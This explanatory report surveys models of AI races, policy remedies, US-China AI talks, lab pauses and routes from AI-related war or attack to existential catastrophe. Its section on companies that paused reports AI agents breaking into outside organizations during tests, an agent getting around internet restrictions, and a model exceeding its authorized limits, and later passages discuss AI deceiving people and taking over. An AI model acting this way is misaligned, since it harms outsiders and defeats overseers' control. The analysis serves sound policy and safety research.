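Abraham and colleagues also describe a race with many rounds. In each round, there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. Until it arrives, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Each country might promise to hold back for as long as the other does and to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is far enough away and the countries earn more in the meantime by both holding back than by both racing. As AGI gets closer, the threat weakens because the countries have fewer years of cooperation to lose.

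*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Each firm can change its speed at any time. Whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, keeping pace with safety is still an equilibrium, but racing no longer is.

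Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model the firms' profits grow by 4% a year when both race, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of safety. Both firms are then better off keeping pace with safety if that risk is above 2% a year. The disaster is shared here too, but it restrains the firms because racing makes it more likely and they have future profits to lose. However, neither firm in this model can end the competition by winning it.

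*Safety Not Guaranteed* models rival states that can wait to learn how to make a technology less risky. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. He models three labs during a "takeoff" that starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three labs were held to the same limit on the share of computing used for research, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

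Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and his result depends on safety knowledge growing steadily while the labs slow down, so these figures are not forecasts.

Labs in the model race because each bears only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and because each wants to win the prize. If they stopped competing for the prize but still ignored the danger they pose to one another, more than 90% of the difference between 75% and 4.1% would disappear. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, 69% would disappear. The prize matters less if the other reason is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it contributes 65% in the first case and 44% in the second. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose the speed he had assumed, so the prize's large role partly results from that assumption.

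### Making the developer pay

Since shared losses cancel out in Tan's model, one remedy is to impose a loss on the leader alone. Tan suggests that a regulator could require a developer to pay a deposit before deploying AGI, and keep the deposit if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit should be 2D, because each of the two countries would lose D in a disaster. In the example with D = 100, a deposit of 200 would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two countries taken together.

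In the formula, the developer loses its deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but Tan proposes that it lose the deposit for any uncertified deployment. If that loss were certain, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as one of 200 has in the formula.

If D were the cost of human extinction, even the smaller sum would be more than anyone could pay. Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit 2D, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help and that the rule is more practical for disasters people would survive. He also concedes that a developer might give up the money in return for total dominance. The competitors in his model are countries, which no regulator can force to pay.

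A company's own risk of loss would have to be severe to stop a race by itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which a company that develops AI unsafely may lose everything it has earned. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) explains that only the company that is ahead can suffer this loss. If both companies must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, both being safe is stable only once the maximum chance of loss reaches about 52%, and both being unsafe remains stable until that chance reaches about 92%.

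### Sharing the prize

A developer has less reason to race if it will get part of the prize even when it loses. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the follower 40% of AGI's value would raise the deployment threshold to 62.5, as would a deposit of 200. If D were 1,000, the share would have to be about 49%. With an equal split, nobody would gain anything by being first.

The other models also suggest that sharing the prize would reduce risk. If the winner in Abraham and colleagues' example paid the loser 25, the gain from accelerating would fall from 20 to 7.5, and restraint would become stable even when c was only 10. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, sharing the prize would be a way to lower enmity. When two teams don't know their capabilities, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero.

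Getting the winner to pay is difficult. A company can sign a "windfall clause", a promise to distribute very large profits from AI, and a court might enforce it. A country that won could ignore its promise, which is the commitment problem again. Money also does not replace military security, so a government that fears conquest may not be reassured by 40% of the profits.

Developers could share knowledge before anyone wins. In *The IAEA Solution*, a country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader gives it other discoveries in return. But if being ahead is very valuable, the bargain works only for some gaps between the two countries.

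Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings about AI capabilities immediately, because none could get ahead. He admits that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too. People who wanted to use the findings to do harm would also read them.

### Checking on rivals

Verification would help countries that are willing to hold back but afraid of being cheated. It lets each side see whether the other is keeping the agreement, and respond if the other side stops. Katzke and Futerman point out that, unlike a binding commitment, verification does not change what anyone gains by racing.

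In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding new capabilities until deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot react to one another, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's. The effect of inspections also depends on what they reveal. Evidence that a rival is keeping its promise builds trust, but evidence that the rival is only slightly behind may make the leader hurry.

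Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also expose military secrets. This would make AI in general very hard to control, because it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about controlling superintelligence projects, which they expect to need unusually large data centres that countries could keep separate from military systems. They concede that spreading training across many sites would make this harder.

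The agreement must also limit how fast labs develop AI. Gan notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In his model, each lab would therefore gain as much from racing as before. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing on safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. If a single lab slowed down voluntarily, its rivals would slow down too, but by less.

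Tan expects verification to work well while both countries are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time to be careful. When they are close, verification might make them less careful, because a country that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with prize-sharing to make coming second less frightening, though the country in second place would still have to trust the winner to share.

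## Evidence of a race, and the case for and against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country or company is racing if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. Those that race avoid any rule that would slow them down and try to slow their rivals. A company that develops AI quickly because customers will pay for a better product, and would do so even without competitors, is not racing in this sense.

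Motives are hard to observe, but some behaviour would be good evidence of a race. A racer would speed up in response to a rival, cut safety work to save time, and refuse limits even if its rivals accepted them. Governments and companies need separate tests, because a government can talk about winning a race without building anything, and companies can race each other while their governments pay little attention.

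### The United States and China

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and note that his administration cites the danger of losing ground as a reason not to regulate AI.

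American policy has been less consistent than these statements. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw relatively little government investment in the most advanced AI. Researchers still moved between companies and countries, and developers still published the weights of many leading models, which would be unlikely in a real race.

The United States restricts chip sales to China to try to slow a rival. But it later allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government was not consistently racing. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The new limits followed a scandal involving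 Nvidia, so they may not have been a response to Chinese progress.

The evidence on safety is also mixed. In early 2025 a cost-cutting drive targeted all federal employees still on probation, which meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including those working on safety. That looks more like carelessness than racing, since a government in a hurry to build AGI would want to keep its experts.

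China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, found no evidence in public statements, investment or the concentration of resources that China was racing to AGI.

China's chip purchases are harder to interpret. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips, and that it is probably many years behind. If China were desperate to build AGI first, it would presumably buy the best chips it could get, though it might accept slower progress now in return for independence later if it expected the United States to cut off its supply.

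The evidence of competition is better in military AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. The United States is also expanding its use of military AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that in September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two countries can have an arms race in drones and battlefield software even if neither is trying to build AGI.

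### Who promotes the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that people associated with the United States have created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare this to past cases in which groups with inside information and a financial interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

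Technology companies have something to gain from persuading the government that it is in a race, since they may get lighter regulation and help against foreign competitors. OpenAI has argued that certain regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, would hurt the United States in a race with China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of measures that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

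People who benefit from promoting a belief may still be right, and Rendall and colleagues accept that some of these people are sincere. Public statements are also weak evidence about a government that keeps many of its plans secret. But the argument is a good reason to seek evidence from people who do not profit from the answer.

The belief that China is racing could also become self-fulfilling. If American leaders accelerate because of it, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to race too. Their response would then seem to confirm the belief, even if China had not originally planned to race.

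### Talks between the two governments

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as candid and constructive. Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to further talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

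In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release. However, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

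Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Chinese state media said Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

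Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but then said that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. The second rule is much weaker, since it might allow a drone to choose its own target, which the first would prohibit.

The governments confirmed a second round of the dialogue for 27 November, but neither appears to have announced any results by early December. Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Military officials had also met in November to discuss crisis communications and how to avoid unsafe encounters. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

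The dialogue is evidence that rivals will accept some restraint. An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. But nothing the two countries have agreed to would slow AI development. Bessent, who told CNBC that "we must stay ahead," said the military understanding would not affect their competition.

### Companies that paused

The claim that competitors cannot slow down predicts that a company will abandon any promise to stop that its rivals have not made. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the clearest support for the prediction, because the new policy makes a pause depend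 on what rivals are doing.

Six months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

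These pauses disprove the most extreme version of the prediction, that competition makes it impossible for any company to stop. They are weaker evidence that a company would slow down for everyone else's benefit. A company whose AI has just attacked outsiders may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop. But the race models are mainly about dangers to other people.

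OpenAI's next pause was broader. After an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access on 20 September, the company said it would pause nearly all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

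Skipping that release probably hurt OpenAI. At least one rival, Google, did not wait for it and announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But by late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi notes in *AI #196*. A leading company can apparently skip a release and bring out another model within about two months. Nobody has yet seen whether such a company would wait a year while a competitor overtook it.

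On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

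An evaluator inside a company slows it down only if someone acts on the evaluator's findings. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone, which fits what the race models predict. But Altman's response suggests that some competitors would welcome an agreement to slow down together, as we would expect if each were racing mainly because the others were.

Meta might be harder to persuade. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, though he also said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November against handing society over to AI, and VOA reports that he urged researchers to leave the "default path".

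The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and has no legal force. It does not limit the speed of AI development, so it barely tests whether competitors can slow down. It does provide for outside checks, which a later agreement on speed would need.

Such an agreement would also need a common measure of speed, because companies cannot keep to a common pace without one. In November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, and proposed using this as a measure of pace, according to thezvi. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But it would miss much of the progress developers make after pretraining.

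### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would provide a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival depended on staying ahead of China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break the general argument into four premises:

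1. It is possible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing or probably will.

Supporters of racing add that AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, so it would be better to have it early. These benefits are a reason to build AGI soon, but not to build it before other countries do, since Americans would probably benefit from a cure for cancer even if another country developed it.

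They also argue that safety research depends on progress in AI, because researchers can learn more about controlling powerful systems by studying them, and advanced AI might do much of the research itself. Aschenbrenner thought that a healthy lead would allow the United States to slow down at the critical moment to do this research, and then to use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime.

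### Would the winner dominate?

The first premise is plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that estimates have since moved much earlier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this premise and object mainly to the second and fourth.

They doubt that a slight lead would be enough to dominate anyone. A country with very advanced AI might overpower a country with today's AI, but not a competitor only a few months behind. A big lead could also be hard to get. If each improvement costs more than the last, followers can catch up more cheaply than the leader can advance, partly by training their own models on the leader's outputs.

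Followers could also steal the leader's weights. One framework rates the security of AI projects from 1 to 5, where a project at level 5 can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. According to *Against racing to AGI*, people generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3. Improving security would take more than a few months, and a racing company might not want to take the time.

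An intelligence explosion could still produce a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would also make losing control more likely, and that a country that has lost control of its AI has no decisive advantage. This weakens the second premise but does not refute it, because a government might still accept a substantial risk of losing control in return for a good chance of dominance.

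### Would an authoritarian winner be worse than a race?

Many people find the third premise the most persuasive. An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage could abolish elections and impose lasting surveillance on the whole world. On the wide definition, that would be an existential catastrophe in itself, so someone can support racing because they care about existential risk.

Rendall and colleagues accept that fear of permanent totalitarian rule is reasonable. But they point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator within the United States, so an American win would not necessarily prevent such rule.

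The comparison also depends on how much danger racing adds. If racing lowered the chance of an authoritarian winner by 20 percentage points but raised the chance of extinction by 5, it would be worthwhile only if extinction were less than four times as bad as authoritarian domination. If it raised the chance of extinction by only 1 point, that threshold would rise to 20 times, and racing would be much easier to defend.

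Researchers do not agree on these probabilities. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. This uncertainty does not favour racing, because the worst outcome is irreversible, but opponents of racing cannot treat extinction as its certain result.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

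A leading developer can use its lead for safety only if it is willing to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer can safely handle AI up to some level of capability, and safety research raises that level. If tests show that its systems are about to exceed that level, the developer has to hold back, and the tests do little good if competition prevents it from doing so.

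Racing also reduces the time available for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Suppose racing brings AGI forward by two years and gives the United States a six-month lead. Even if the country spent the whole lead on safety, it would have 18 months less for that work than if nobody had raced.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the last six months are more useful than the earlier two years, because researchers would then have far better systems to study and use. This may be true of some technical problems, but it is much less likely to be true of laws, treaties and public debate, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say cannot go arbitrarily fast.

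Technical safety also addresses only some of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: a takeover by misaligned AGI, deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that leads to social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. If each independently had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Eliminating the risk of a misaligned takeover would lower this only to about 19%.

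Rendall and colleagues identify further gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would have to want a safety regime once it had won the race, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

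### Does racing make sense if the rival might race?

Each country partly controls whether the fourth premise is true, because racing gives its rival a reason to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simple payoffs to show how their objections change the decision. Their argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size.

| What the countries do | Payoff according to supporters of racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting the prize |
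|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two versions are prisoner's dilemmas, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the last version, racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. On these numbers alone, even a slight suspicion that the rival will race would justify racing.

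The argument against racing therefore depends on whether restraint can influence the rival. Suppose racing would certainly provoke the rival to race, which would leave the country with a payoff of 1. Holding back would be better as long as it gave at least a one-in-three chance that the rival would hold back too. If racing would not affect the rival, holding back would never be better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, a situation they consider unrealistic because no country is bound to race whatever happens. They also suggest the payoffs may understate the danger, because human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between two countries were worse than losing, holding back would be better even against a rival that is certain to race.

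### Three dangers of an American race

Rendall and colleagues think the United States would face three dangers if it provoked China into a race to superintelligence. It could lose the race, it could cause a war that might turn nuclear, or humanity could lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races. In the third, both countries would lose to the AI.

Besides taking resources away from safety research, a race would make the United States and China less willing to cooperate on it. Secrecy would also prevent a proper public debate about the risks. Danger would also come from outside those two governments, since a 2020 study found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

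When there are many developers, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe enough to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is about 65%. Real developers' judgments would not be fully independent, because they would share some information and some mistakes, but the caution of the others would still not undo a release by one.

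An agreement between the United States and China would not bind everyone else, which is also a problem for the case against racing. The two countries have most of the leading companies, so slowing both would gain time. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The extra time would help only if researchers and governments used it to make such systems safer or to prepare for them.

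Rendall and colleagues favour cooperation on safety even if the two countries cannot agree to limit AI. Neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research would be riskier if it also helped a rival build more capable AI, so governments would probably need to choose carefully what to share.

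## From war, attack or seizure of power to existential catastrophe

A nuclear war over AGI, an AI-designed plague or an AI-assisted coup would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone, left survivors who could never rebuild, or put people permanently under someone else's control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats these three outcomes separately and points out that evidence of severe harm does not establish any of them. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why people living far apart, in very different conditions, would all fail to adapt.

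### Nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. The strongest fires could carry soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air within weeks. Sunlight would heat the soot, making it rise higher, and winds would spread it around the world. It could stay up for years, blocking sunlight and cooling the ground, so crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

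In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated how many people might starve. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the results in crop and fishery models. The five smaller amounts represent wars between India and Pakistan. The largest represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies that also includes attacks on China.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Nuclear weapons | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
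|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, the average temperature over farmland would fall by almost 15°C, and the main crops would provide about 90% fewer calories three to four years later. For comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler during the last ice age than it is now.

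For these figures, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year, and give people half of the grain that now feeds livestock. They left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and damage to the ozone layer, all of which would make the famine worse. They also left out greenhouses, cold-tolerant crops and foods such as seaweed, which might save many people.

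After a nuclear war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world. But such equal sharing is hard to imagine, because more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world produced more than enough food.

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much soot from a nuclear war would rise that high. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at Livermore and Los Alamos, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, generally do not.

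Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their conclusions, because a nuclear first strike looks less useful if the smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests. He may be right, but the laboratories' motives do not affect how high the smoke would rise. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, rose further as the sun heated it, and lasted for months. This supports the basic mechanism, but the smoke contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war Xia and colleagues modelled. City fires may also behave differently from forest fires.

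*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review by the National Academies, requested by the US Congress. The review committee did no modelling, and fallout was outside its remit. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, and thought countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than all of them. Its largest war is therefore less than half the size of the largest in Xia and colleagues' study. This is only mildly reassuring, since 500 weapons were enough to leave 2.5 billion people without food in that study's model.

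The National Academies committee found too many unknowns to predict how bad the effects would be. Nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn, how rubble burns, or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain. The committee found that uncertainty is greatest about the fires and how ecosystems and people would respond, and that it accumulates from one step to the next. It recommends a coordinated programme to compare different models. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

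Extinction would be unlikely even if the more pessimistic scientists are right about the soot. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, there would be enough food for roughly 1.4 billion people. Australia and New Zealand would lose much less of their food than most countries, though they would probably receive many refugees. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear weapons could not produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. He also writes that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

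Being spread across the planet does not protect humanity from every catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* notes that some past cataclysms might wipe out humanity if they happened today. The argument that nuclear war would not cause extinction is also based on today's weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that very advanced AI could help states develop weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, so a war fought after such AI existed might be much worse than one fought to prevent its development.

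### Why a plague might miss some people

A contagious disease can spread to people whom nobody targeted, so it could more plausibly cause human extinction than nuclear war could. But it must keep spreading to new people, and an outbreak slows when people die, become immune or avoid one another. Some people may also survive an infection that kills almost everyone else.

Isolation can protect whole communities. In 1918 American Samoa quarantined arriving ships and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship carrying the disease and lost about a fifth of its people.

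A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. According to Scientific American, even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an attacker would therefore need a disease that killed almost everyone it infected and reached almost everyone, including people hiding from it.

Suppose that 1,000 communities cut themselves off and that the disease has an independent 99% chance of reaching each one. The chance that it reaches them all is about 1 in 23,000. If its chance of reaching each one were 99.99%, the chance that it reached them all would be about 90%. In reality, the communities' chances would be linked, because many would depend on the same supply ships and a late warning would hurt all of them at once. A community that escaped the disease would also need food and enough people to sustain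 its population.

Good disease surveillance could therefore help prevent extinction even if it failed to prevent a pandemic, since a warning that came too late for most cities might still come in time for an island.

### RAND's study of extinction

In RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

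They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not say whether extinction from pathogens was likely, but could not rule it out. They thought it was probably possible to design pathogens that would kill nearly everyone, but an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves.

RAND's most surprising result was that a few hundred million tonnes of some industrial gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND thought ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND called the industrial gases a true extinction threat that might disprove the hypothesis, though it was unclear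 how AI would help. Somebody would have to make the gases on that scale for a long time without other countries noticing or stopping them.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they would help it and not discover its plan, and the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it. They thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

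RAND also concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless someone was trying to cause it. If that is right, a malevolent AI is much more likely to cause extinction than a war over AGI, in which both governments want their own people to survive. A race would raise the risk of extinction mainly because it could produce an AI that aimed to kill everyone or was indifferent to human survival.

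The conclusion is less secure when disasters combine. The Sociable quotes RAND as accepting that an attacker might use several methods together and that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. A war could therefore lead to extinction without anyone wanting it, if a pandemic or volcanic eruption followed while the survivors were still weak.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI would not have to kill everyone in one campaign. Once it had taken control, it could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. This answers the problem of isolated communities well, because the AI could search for them for as long as it needed. But the objection assumes that the AI has already taken control, which would be the hard part.

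### Whether survivors could rebuild

European civilization recovered from the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. In Xia and colleagues' worst case, 1.4 billion people would still have enough food. That is about as many as were alive in the late nineteenth century, and they would have far more knowledge in their libraries than people had then, and a great deal of metal to salvage. Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, so starting again may not require much luck.

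Recovery could be slow but still possible. A population of 5,000 that grew by 1% a year would reach 8 billion in about 1,400 years. At 0.1% a year, it would take about 14,000 years, which is still short compared with how long humans have existed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a recovered civilization would only need to be capable of a worthwhile future, and would not have to restore today's institutions or technologies.

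The comparison with the Black Death has limits, because the plague left fields, tools and animals intact. After a nuclear winter, people would face years of bad harvests while they ran out of fuel and spare parts and lost the specialists who maintained complicated machinery. The philosopher William MacAskill is fairly optimistic about recovery, but he worries that earlier generations will have burned the most accessible coal. Survivors could use charcoal and water power instead, but industrializing would probably be harder.

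A long recovery also leaves more time for something else to go wrong. If rebuilding took 1,000 years and each century carried a 1% risk of another disaster that killed the survivors, they would have about a 90% chance of lasting long enough to rebuild. If the risk were 10% a century, their chance would be only 35%. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree about people's ability to rebuild but disagree about the chance of recovery, because they expect different dangers along the way.

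AI could be one of those dangers. A malevolent AI that was still running might attack every new settlement it found, whereas survivors of a natural disaster have no enemy trying to stop them from rebuilding. If a war destroyed the AI along with everything else, later generations might rebuild it and face the same risks.

### A tyranny that never ends

The winner of an AI race might use a decisive strategic advantage to disarm every other country and then rule them all. An executive with AI secretly loyal to them might take over one powerful country first. On the wide definition, either regime could be an existential catastrophe if it never ended, even if almost everyone survived.

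No past tyranny has been permanent. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. Stalin died, and his successors released many of his prisoners. In 1989 the East German authorities did not fire on the huge crowds in Leipzig. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that succession is a particular weakness of totalitarian regimes, and that a totalitarian world government would be more durable because it would have no foreign rivals.

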